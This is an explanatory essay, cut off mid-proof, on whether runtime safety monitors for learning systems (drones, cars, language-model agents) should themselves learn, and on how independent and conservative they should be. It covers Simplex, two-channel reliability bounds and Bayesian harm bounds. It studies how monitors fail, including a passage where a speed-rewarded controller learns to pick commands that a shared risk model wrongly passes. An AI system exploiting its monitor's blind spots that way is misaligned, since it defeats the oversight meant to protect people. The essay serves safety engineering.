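# Should a safety monitor learn, and how differently from the system it guards?

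## What a safety monitor does, and the case for making it learn differently

A safety monitor is a component that checks another system's actions while that system runs, and blocks or replaces those it classifies as dangerous. The guarded system has usually learned its behaviour from data, as with a drone's flight controller, a car's driving software or a language model. Engineers also use the terms safety filter, safety layer, shield and guardrail, and some reserve "monitor" for the part that assesses actions, with a separate part to block them.

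Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace the safety monitor, before its use with machine learning, to dependability engineering, where experts write safety rules in advance and a monitor checks the system's state against them. This works well when sensors can measure what matters, such as speed or distance, but badly for a neural network that reads camera images, because a rule about the values of single neurons means little to a safety engineer. Many newer monitors therefore learn statistical patterns of failure from data. But a monitor that learns can go wrong in the same ways as the system it guards. One proposed remedy is for the monitor to learn independently of that system and more conservatively, erring towards refusal when the evidence leaves safety in doubt.

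### One cycle of a drone near the ground

Simple models of flight are inaccurate when a small drone descends fast and stops just above the floor. The propellers push air down against the floor, which adds upward thrust. *Episodic Koopman Learning of Nonlinear Robot Dynamics* (2020) describes this effect, which engineers call ground effect. A controller therefore has to learn the maneuver partly by trying it, and some of its attempts would end in a crash. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) flew a real quadrotor in this situation, with a controller so untrained that it began by letting the vehicle fall.

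The control cycle repeats many times a second. The controller reads the drone's height and vertical speed and proposes a motor thrust. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor predicts where the command would take the drone and checks whether a fallback could still prevent a crash from there. The fallback is an action that the designers assume to be safe, in this case full thrust. The monitor passes the command unchanged if the fallback would still work, and otherwise uses the fallback instead. On the next cycle, the controller proposes a new command.

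The monitor has to look further ahead than the next instant. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of such designs, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that a drone is already unsafe if it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Suppose that full thrust slows a descent by 5 metres per second squared. A drone falling at speed v then needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 0.9 metres at 3 metres per second. At that speed, it can just stop in time from a height of 1 metre, but from 0.8 metres no command can prevent a crash.

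Now suppose that uncertain air forces could weaken the braking by up to 1.5 metres per second squared. The worst-case stopping distance grows to about 1.3 metres, so a monitor that allows for the worst case has to step in well above the 1-metre height that looked safe before. The safe set, the states that the monitor currently certifies as safe, has shrunk and the controller has less room to practise in, even though only the monitor's estimate of the air has changed.

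Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem about this arrangement. If the drone starts in a state where the fallback works, and the monitor passes only commands after which the fallback will still work, then the drone stays safe for all time, whatever the controller proposes. The fallback may never have to act; it only has to remain available. This is useful for learning systems because the guarantee holds even while the controller is unskilled. However, the theorem assumes that the monitor's predictions are right, or at least that the truth lies within the errors they allow for. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the practical conditions: up-to-date estimates of the state with justified bounds on their error, a corrective action that the machine can carry out, and a backup for when the computation itself fails.

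Some monitors replace the whole command, and others make the smallest change that restores safety. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most are still binary, either leaving the command alone or overriding it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the scheme beyond physical machines to AI systems that interact with people. It replaces the drone monitor's pessimistic model of the air with a pessimistic prediction of what the person will do.

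### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a dangerous action that the monitor lets through. A false alarm is a safe action that it refuses. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a monitor on a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Besides misses and false alarms, they count cases where the monitor spots the obstacle and brakes but the car crashes anyway. They measure protection by coverage, which is the number of crashes the monitor prevents divided by the number the guarded system would have caused alone.

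A false alarm briefly interrupts the drone's practice, but a miss may destroy the drone, so the monitor should lean toward refusing commands. Let p be the probability that a proposed command leads to a crash, M the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm. Passing the command has an expected loss of p × M, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a crash is as bad as 999 needless interruptions, the monitor should refuse any command with more than one chance in a thousand of causing a crash. Refusing commands just above that threshold is right even though nearly all of them would have been harmless.

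The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Since the 1960s, computer security has had a rule that a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A mistake in such a system usually leads to a refused request, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake that gives the wrong person access can go unnoticed as long as everybody behaves normally. Similarly, engineers notice when a drone keeps stopping for no reason, but a gap in the monitor's protection may stay hidden until the drone needs that protection.

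However, false alarms can also do harm. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, as Terrosi and colleagues note, so F can itself include accidents. And a robot that never moves is safe but useless. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore calls for a monitor that keeps the system available as well as out of dangerous states, within the limits of the onboard hardware.

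### What a monitor can learn, and when

The first candidate is a model of the world. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) had a simulated drone learn the force of the ground effect from its own landings. They also bounded the error in this estimate and used the bound to decide which faster landing was safe to try next.

A monitor can also learn a classifier of harm, which maps a situation directly to a verdict. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added many combinations of haze and blur to the images given to a network that reads road signs, and recorded how far its accuracy fell under each. They then trained a second network to recognise, from the image alone, how bad the conditions were. In conditions where the sign reader's accuracy stays above 70%, the car drives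 normally. Between 70% and 40%, its top speed is reduced, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person.

Finally, designers can set the threshold for blocking an action by hand or fit it to records of past cases. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors that compute the probability that each action keeps the system safe and block actions whose probability is too low.

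Any of these can happen only before deployment or continue during operation. The road-sign monitor learns once and stays fixed until its developers retrain the sign reader, when they also build a new monitor. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues could revise its model of the air while flying. Engineers can test a fixed monitor in the exact form in which it will operate, but if a monitor keeps learning, they can test only its starting point and learning rule.

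The learning rule is often Bayesian. The monitor starts with probabilities for rival hypotheses and revises them into posterior probabilities as data come in. Suppose the drone's monitor begins with a 90% probability that the air near the floor is calm and 10% that there is a strong downdraught. It then measures a drop that is four times as likely in a downdraught as in calm air. The weights become 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 4, so the posterior probability of a downdraught is 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. A second, independent reading of the same kind raises it to 64%. But the calculation divides probability only among the hypotheses the monitor was given. If the real trouble is a failing motor and that isn't one of them, the probabilities will still add up to one, and the monitor may become very confident in a false hypothesis.

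The other basic difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations that arise in use and those in training. Vardal and colleagues warn that after such a shift a model can lose accuracy while its reported confidence stays as high as before. Sometimes only the form of the inputs changes, as with new weather or lighting, and sometimes the content does, as when a new kind of object appears. The learning drone causes a shift through its own practice. The physics of landing stays constant, but to learn to land faster the drone has to try landings faster than any it has made, so the flights that most need checking are the ones least like the monitor's data. However, unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger. Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle some strange inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones.

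### The argument in five steps

(1) *The guarded system keeps meeting new situations, and a monitor fixed in advance will not fit them all.* *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Its designers can prove it safe if they assume that the sonar is accurate and the vehicle responds to commands as modelled. Murky water or a strong current breaks that assumption, and the vehicle may then hit an obstacle. Fisac and colleagues argue that assuming the worst from the start shrinks the safe set and leaves the controller little freedom to learn, while a more generous assumption may be false of the real machine.

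(2) *A monitor that learns can learn something false, and often nothing else will catch what it misses.* *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) treats confidence in monitors built from data as an open problem, much like confidence in the models they watch. According to Hsu and colleagues, monitors that rely on a neural network's estimate of danger have either no guarantee or a statistical one that holds only if deployment resembles training. We shouldn't count on that resemblance, for the reasons given in step (1). The monitor may catch the controller's errors, but if it misses one, there is often nothing else to keep the drone from hitting the floor. Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) disliked relying so heavily on one component and wanted safety to come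 from the model and the monitor together.

(3) *The monitor's errors should therefore lean towards refusal.* The arithmetic of M and F still applies when the monitor's value for p is itself doubtful. It also gives a reason for the monitor and the controller to treat the same evidence differently. A controller can reasonably aim for the best average result, while the monitor has to allow for the worst result that the evidence leaves open. How far the monitor should lean is disputed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) finds that monitors that place no confidence in learned components are much too conservative for robots that cannot do their job without learned perception.

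(4) *The monitor helps only where it does not fail together with the guarded system.* If the controller and the monitor both learned from flights in still air, then in a downdraught the controller will descend too fast and the monitor will not intervene. Such joint failures can become more common even as the controller improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller causes 100 dangerous situations in some period and the monitor resolves 90. After more training the controller causes only 40, but these are unusual and the monitor resolves only 25, so crashes rise from 10 to 15. Terrosi and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated car, where further training could make the controller safer by itself but the car with its monitor less safe. They had followed the usual advice and given the monitor a different sensor from the controller's, but this did not prevent the effect.

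(5) *So the monitor's learning should be more conservative than the guarded system's, and independent of it.* It should be conservative because nothing else catches the dangers it misses, and independent because a check is useless if it errs in the same places as the system it checks. A monitor can have either property without the other, since a very cautious one can still share the controller's errors and an independent one can take too many risks. The two properties may even conflict, because a monitor that has to ignore the controller's flight data has less to learn from and so needs wider margins, which cause more false alarms.

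Instead of learning differently, a monitor could learn in the same way as the guarded system or not learn at all. In the first case, it learns from the same data or even shares the same model. The drone of Liu and colleagues comes close to this. It uses a single learned model of the air forces both to help steer and to certify its landings, although certification uses the model's worst case and steering uses its best estimate. The monitor's knowledge then grows as fast as the controller's, and nobody has to collect a second set of data. For monitors that never learn, Könighofer and colleagues survey shields that engineers compute from a formal statement of what must not happen and a model of the environment. The shields' guarantee holds as long as the model includes everything that matters for safety. The engineers in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data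 and runtime monitors* reported that safety in industry often rests on monitors without any machine learning, because most safety standards do not suit the way people develop learned models.

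## Monitors that never learn

The case for a monitor that never learns rests on simplicity. People can check a small, fixed program far more thoroughly than anything that learned its behaviour from data. If the program is simple enough, they can even claim that it may never fail, which is a stronger claim than a low failure rate.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

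*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and also have a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast program first, through an interface that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A check then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and the engineers know the longest time the job can take.

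This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Commands to a physical machine can rarely be checked this way, since nobody can tell from a single rudder command whether it was correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the machine from there, even a wrong command would do no lasting harm. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state from which the simple controller couldn't stabilise the machine, and allows the rest. The drone monitor described earlier has the same structure, with full thrust as its simple controller.

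Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software that optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The backup uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the backup could stabilise it.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and keeps working under every fault the designers allowed for. These conditions do not depend on the quality of the complex part, which could be a neural network that its developers retrain every night. It could also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump, which has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

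### The possibly perfect channel

Regulators seldom accept that any program, however simple, is certain to be free of faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) therefore ask what follows if the simple part is only probably fault-free.

The question came out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim believably that it has no faults, so it was only required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

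Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let a be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and b the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if the simple channel is perfect. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails and simple channel is imperfect).

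The two sides need not be equal, because an imperfect channel may still work on this particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that and assume that an imperfect channel fails whenever the main one does. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

P(main channel fails, given that the simple channel is imperfect) × b.

Imperfection is a property of the simple channel as a whole. Knowing that it has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether the main channel will fail on the demand at hand, so the first factor is simply a, and

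P(system fails) ≤ a × b.

This last step does not work for two channels that both merely fail rarely. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the other is more likely to fail too, and multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

The result depends on knowing a and b, and b is an unusual quantity because a given program either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating b as the share of faulty programs among all those that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about a and b, and these beliefs can be linked. If the main channel fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in the simple channel more likely.

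To deal with this, Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability c to the existence of a cause that would defeat both channels, and assume that the system always fails if one exists. The bound becomes c + (1 − c) × a × b. They consider c = 1/100,000, a = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100 plausible and conservative for a well-designed system. This gives about 2 failures in 100,000 demands, fifty times better than the main channel alone. Half of that comes from c, so reducing b by a factor of a hundred would only halve the bound. Making the system much safer therefore requires looking for shared causes.

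The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a system continuously. The rate of dangerous failures that get past the monitor is at most s + f × b, where f is the guarded system's rate of dangerous failures and s is the rate of failures from parts the system and monitor share, such as sensors. With one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours and b = 1/1,000, the bound is one undetected failure per million hours, plus s. If the guarded system learns, retraining it changes f but not b, so engineers would have to measure only f again after each update.

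### Perfect with respect to what?

A monitor can be perfect only with respect to the property its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays during the recovery.

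Shared parts caused the trouble in their other case, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfers between tanks was issuing the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device measured fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and one still counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers designed it this way to avoid false alarms. They think a simple check of how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

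They conclude that the match between a monitored property and the real danger is a matter of "reliability, not perfection", because it is better in some situations than in others. Even if a fixed monitor's code is perfect, its rule about the world can fail more in some situations than in others, and the monitor then loses its convenient independence from the guarded system for that part of the risk.

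### Why a learned monitor can hardly claim perfection

Suppose a monitor is a neural network that classifies camera images as safe or dangerous. Its developers will normally test it and report an error rate. If it missed even one danger in the test, it is imperfect, so b equals 1 and the bound reduces to the failure rate of the guarded system alone. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure in the final assessment invalidates the claim, and the whole channel has to be replaced.

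A test with no failures would not be enough either. The evidence they have in mind for a small b includes a formal specification of the critical property, a proof that the software meets it, and a design simple enough for people to trust the proof. Nobody has a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which is usually why the developers used learning. If the monitor keeps learning in operation, each update produces a different program, so the evidence for the old one no longer applies. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, likewise restrict the product bound to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

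A learned monitor may still prevent most accidents. But engineers have to measure how often it fails together with the guarded system, because they cannot get that figure by multiplying the two failure rates.

A defender of learning could point to mixed designs, in which a small verified program does the checking and only one number in it, such as the strength of the wind, comes from data. That number may be wrong even if the program is perfect, but so may a number that an engineer chose by hand, as the 40 degrees per second on Flight 903 shows. The fixed monitor's advantage is therefore large only when the danger is easy to define and measure, and it shrinks when the danger is hard to recognise.

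### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A for the most critical. Littlewood and Rushby report that the aircraft guidelines of the time allowed designers to build a level A system from a level C main channel and a level A monitor, so the stricter requirement could apply to the simpler part.

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will initially accept components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only if no part of them needs level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA set these limits because methods for showing compliance at the highest levels do not exist yet, and it intends to revisit the limits as experience grows. Under these limits and the older guidelines, a learned component could serve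 as the level C main channel but not as the level A monitor that checks it.

These limits apply to learned components whether or not they keep learning in service. The guidance is less direct about whether they may keep learning. NASA slides on EASA's first guidance say it is aimed at "supervised, off-line learning", in which training happens before the system goes into use. The March 2024 paper defines "learning assurance" as showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements. This is hard to show while the component is still learning. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists sensitivity to model updates as one of the problems that distinguish AI from conventional software, and asks for controlled configurations and monitoring after deployment.

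The rules are still developing. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that addresses reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Comments closed in August.

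### A safer driver in a less safe car

In tests on their simulated car, Terrosi and colleagues found that engineers could not assess a very ordinary kind of fixed monitor once and then rely on it while the guarded system changed. This result contradicts the impression given so far that one assessment of a fixed monitor is enough.

The driver was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor used no machine learning. It used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it braked hard when the car came too close to stop in time. The researchers saved the driver at five stages of training and left the monitor unchanged. Each of the five drivers faced the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations at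 each level.

They first let the driver run without the monitor and recorded every trip until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each trip with the monitor watching, allowed it to brake only during the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and calculated its coverage from the crashes it prevented. The comparison is clean because the monitor faces exactly the emergencies the driver created. The procedure also favors the monitor, because its braking could never cause a crash in this test.

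Between stages 2 and 5, the driver improved by itself from 0.50 to 0.29 crashes per kilometre in default traffic, while the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The crash rate of the complete car is the driver's crash rate multiplied by the share that the monitor fails to prevent:

- Stage 2: 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.120 crashes per kilometre.
- Stage 5: 0.29 × 0.43 = 0.125 crashes per kilometre.

The driver's crashes fell to about 0.58 times their earlier level, but the share that got past the monitor rose to about 1.79 times its earlier level, so slightly more crashes got past the monitor overall. The monitor still helped at every stage, but it helped the better driver less.

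The same thing happened in the other three traffic conditions:

| Traffic | Driver alone, stage 2 → 5 (crashes per km) | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Car with monitor, stage 2 → 5 (crashes per km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
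| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Averaged over the four conditions, the crash rate of the car with its monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. This error may be more worrying for safety assessment than the rise itself, because the engineer would have expected a clear improvement while the crash rate was rising.

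Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each traffic condition had 600 trips, and if most of them ended in a crash, chance alone would move a coverage figure by only about two percentage points. A fall of 19 points is far larger than that. But the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could be due to chance, so the default condition by itself doesn't establish that the car became less safe. The stronger evidence is that the increases were larger in heavier traffic and that all four conditions changed in the same direction.

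The reversal also depends on which stages are compared. At stage 1 the car with its monitor crashed 0.228 times per kilometre in default traffic, so training made the complete car much safer overall. The driver also got worse between stages 2 and 3. All five stages appear to come from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently. Terrosi and colleagues call for repeated training to find out how likely each pattern is.

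They also acknowledge that even the best driver crashed about once every three and a half kilometres, which no manufacturer would allow on a road. They chose such an immature driver because it produces enough crashes to count. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, and say it doesn't show whether the effect is common or rare in real vehicles. But it does rule out any safety argument that assumes coverage stays constant.

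The experiment does not contradict Littlewood and Rushby. A perfect monitor has a coverage of 1 with every driver, so training the driver cannot reduce it. The lidar monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes from the start, so it is certainly imperfect and does not lower the product bound. The bound depends on the chance that the monitor is perfect, not on whether it stays the same. A monitor that never changes still faces a changing mix of dangers if the system it guards is learning.

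### Retrain the monitor, or repeat the test?

Terrosi and colleagues conclude from their driving study that engineers should test the driver and the monitor together after every change to the driver. The study could also be taken as an argument for a monitor that learns, since such a monitor might keep up with the driver's new mistakes, but they did not test one.

This takes a lot of driving, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target is one crash in 10 million kilometres. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a car has to drive about 30 million kilometres without a crash. Testing the driver and the monitor separately seems to require much less testing. If the driver causes one dangerous situation in 10,000 kilometres and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, multiplying the two rates gives the target. Tens of thousands of kilometres would give a rough value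 for the driver's rate, and about 3,000 staged emergencies without a miss would support the monitor's.

But the staged emergencies have to be the kinds this driver gets into, and after an update, nobody knows what those are until the new driver has produced some. Collecting 3,000 of them at one per 10,000 kilometres takes 30 million kilometres, so the saving disappears. Simulation makes that distance easier to cover, and engineers can steer a simulator towards dangerous situations, but then they have to show that it finds the same kinds of danger as ordinary driving would.

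A learning monitor would still need the joint test whenever the driver changes, and would need it again after its own retraining, because its coverage would then be unknown. It would also need examples of the driver's latest failures, which become scarcer as the driver improves. Learning might still raise coverage, which could be very valuable, but it could not replace the joint test.

A Simplex monitor could need less testing. The lidar monitor waits for an emergency and then tries to resolve it, so its success depends on which emergencies the driver creates. A Simplex monitor steps in earlier, while the simple controller can still recover, whatever mistake brought the machine to that point. If the engineers have drawn the boundary of the recoverable region correctly, training the driver cannot reduce the protection. For a car in traffic, that boundary depends on what other people may do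 and what the sensors can see, which are the things a fixed rule is most likely to get wrong.

Engineers can also revise a fixed monitor by hand between versions. Sha notes that the sorting system's guaranteed performance rises whenever someone replaces the slow program with a faster verified one. The designers of a braking monitor could similarly study the crashes it missed and add a sensor or lengthen the safe distance. A longer distance should prevent more crashes, but it will also cause more unnecessary braking. The lidar monitor already raised false alarms in up to 1% of safe moments, which could mean one every ten seconds at the simulator's ten steps per second.

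## What it means for a monitor to be more conservative

Engineers can make a braking monitor more conservative by lengthening its safe distance, and they can see exactly what they have changed. With a monitor that learns, "more conservative than the guarded system" can mean at least four things. For example, a drone's controller might estimate a 2% risk of crashing on a certain landing.

- The monitor may agree on the 2% but accept less risk, so that it refuses a landing the controller would try. This is a lower risk threshold.
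- It may put the risk at 6%, because its designers built it to err upwards. This is a deliberately pessimistic estimate.
- It may hold several theories about the air near the floor and use the highest risk that any credible theory gives, while the controller uses the average. This is judgement by the worst plausible hypothesis.
- It may forbid a kind of landing after one near-crash, but allow it again only after many good landings. This is slower permission than prohibition.

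Slow permission is a rule for revising verdicts over time, and designers can combine it with any other kind of caution. The other kinds apply to a single verdict, and they behave very differently when the monitor's model of the world is wrong.

### Why not just lower the threshold?

Under the rule given earlier, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should refuse any command with a probability of harm above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The controller may in effect use a different limit, because the reward it learned from can penalize a crash more or less heavily. If that reward makes a crash only 19 times as bad as an interruption, the controller will accept a crash risk of up to 5%.

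A sceptic could argue that the monitor and the controller need to differ only in the limit they apply, and can share one model and therefore every probability. If those probabilities are right, inflating them for the monitor does harm. A monitor that doubles every probability and then refuses above 1% is refusing whenever the original probability is above 0.5%. That limit would be correct if a miss were as bad as 199 false alarms, but it is only as bad as 99, so the extra refusals do more harm than good.

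But the probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the drone's model is based on flights in still air, and it estimates a 0.01% risk for a fast landing through a downdraught when the real risk is 20%. Limits of 1% and 0.1% would both allow the landing. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop every ordinary landing whose real risk is 0.01%. Lowering the limit makes the monitor stricter in all situations, including those where its model is accurate.

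Sharing the model makes this worse, because the controller doesn't choose its commands at random. Suppose the model puts the risk of each of 1,000 possible commands at 0.1%. It is right about 990 of them, but the other ten carry a risk of 20%. A command picked at random then has an average risk of 0.3%, well within the limit. But if those ten also produce the fastest landings, a controller rewarded for speed will learn to pick them. The risk of a typical command then rises to 20%, and the monitor still passes it because the shared model puts its risk at 0.1%.

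One repair keeps the doubtful model and fits the limit to recorded outcomes. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate phone apps. The monitor scores each proposed action for risk, and the designers collect cases where they know whether the action was harmful. They then choose the highest limit at which the harmful actions that slip under it, plus one, make up no more than a set share of the cases, plus one. With 499 cases and a budget of 1%, four harmful actions may slip under. The expected rate of harm then stays within the budget even if the scores are badly calibrated. (The formula counts harm per proposed action, so if the monitor refuses half of all proposals, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful.)

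This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that new cases come from the same source as the recorded ones. A controller that is still learning breaks that condition whenever it finds a new kind of landing. The fitted limit corrects the model's errors in familiar situations, but it can't do much about the downdraught if none of the recorded landings included one.

### An estimate that errs on purpose

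A pessimistic estimate adds a margin that depends on how much data the monitor has. The simplest version uses a standard upper confidence limit. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) sorts past decisions into bins by type of action and risk score, then computes this limit on the share of unsafe decisions in each bin. Whether an action may go ahead depends only on the limit. The limit never falls as the risk score rises, so a riskier action can't be easier to approve just because its bin had few unsafe decisions by chance.

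If a bin holds 100 decisions and none was unsafe, the observed rate is zero but the 95% upper limit is about 3%, so a monitor that requires the limit to be below 1% still refuses. The limit falls below 1% only after 299 decisions with none unsafe. The margin is therefore large when data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate. Lowering the threshold would not have this effect. Gaussian process bounds apply the same idea to continuous quantities such as the force of the air. The calculation assumes that the decisions in a bin are independent and equally risky, but decisions from the same run are often not independent.

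Bins are impractical for a walking robot with dozens of continuous measurements. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the pessimistic estimate in deep reinforcement learning. Its monitor is a critic, a neural network that estimates the probability that an action in a given state will eventually lead to failure. The critic learns only from a signal that a failure, such as a fall, has occurred.

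Ordinary training fits the critic to the recorded outcomes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add two terms to the training objective. One raises the estimated risk of actions that the current controller would choose, and the other lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The two terms roughly cancel when the controller repeats what it has already done, but the first outweighs the second when the controller would choose something new. As a result, the critic overestimates the danger of untried actions in particular.

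Before each step, the controller draws an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the controller draws again, up to 100 times. If every draw fails, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. There is no fallback in the sense used so far, so the critic can steer the robot away from danger but can't stop it from taking an action above the threshold.

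The paper also proves an upper bound on each updated controller's probability of failure. The bound is the permitted failure rate, plus a term for sampling error and a term for how far the controller moved in the update, minus a term for how much the critic overestimates the risk of failure. A more pessimistic critic increases the subtracted term, which can offset the two added terms and keep actual failures within the permitted rate.

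They tested the method on five simulated tasks: two mazes with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot walks. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and the controllers performed their tasks about as well or better. One of those earlier methods, which estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among several critics, also got close to zero failures, but much later in training than the deliberately pessimistic critic did.

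Stricter thresholds produced fewer failures and slower learning. Quite a few failures remained even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted rate to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, before it has trained on enough failures to predict them. Failures dropped below the permitted rate after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable when there is only a failure signal to learn from, so a drone that must never crash would need another source of knowledge.

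The critic and the controller also learn from the same stored experience, so this monitor is not independent of the system it guards, even though it is more conservative.

### The most cautious credible theory

A critic that errs upwards gives a single number without describing what might go wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a list of theories, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm. The paper compares the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The right member could lose a vote, but if the committee always adopts the highest risk that any member gives, its estimate is never too low. However, one member who greatly overestimates risk could then block everything, so the committee should ignore members whose theories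 fit the evidence badly.

The reason is that testing can't cover every situation. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls tests for dangerous behaviour useful but insufficient. A monitor that bounds the risk of each action as it comes up only has to be right about the current situation.

Suppose the drone's monitor has three theories about the air over a landing spot, with these posteriors and probabilities of harm from the proposed landing:

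| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Gusts | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Strong downdraught | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.043, which is the average probability of harm. A monitor that uses the average with a limit of 0.05 lets the drone land, which is the right decision if the posteriors are right. But the posteriors depend on the prior probabilities, which are often guesses. If the designers had given the downdraught five times as much prior weight relative to the other theories, the average would be about 0.11 and the monitor would refuse. The highest probability of harm on the list is 0.90 in both cases, so judging by the worst credible theory makes the verdict depend less on exact weights, although it then depends heavily on which theories count as credible.

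Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same source. They assume that the list contains the true theory and that its prior probability is above zero. The posterior of the truth then approaches 1, so from some point on the truth has the highest posterior. Now take the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and call it the cautious theory. In the table it is the downdraught. The bound follows in three steps:

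1. The cautious theory's product is at least as large as the truth's product, because the monitor picked the largest.
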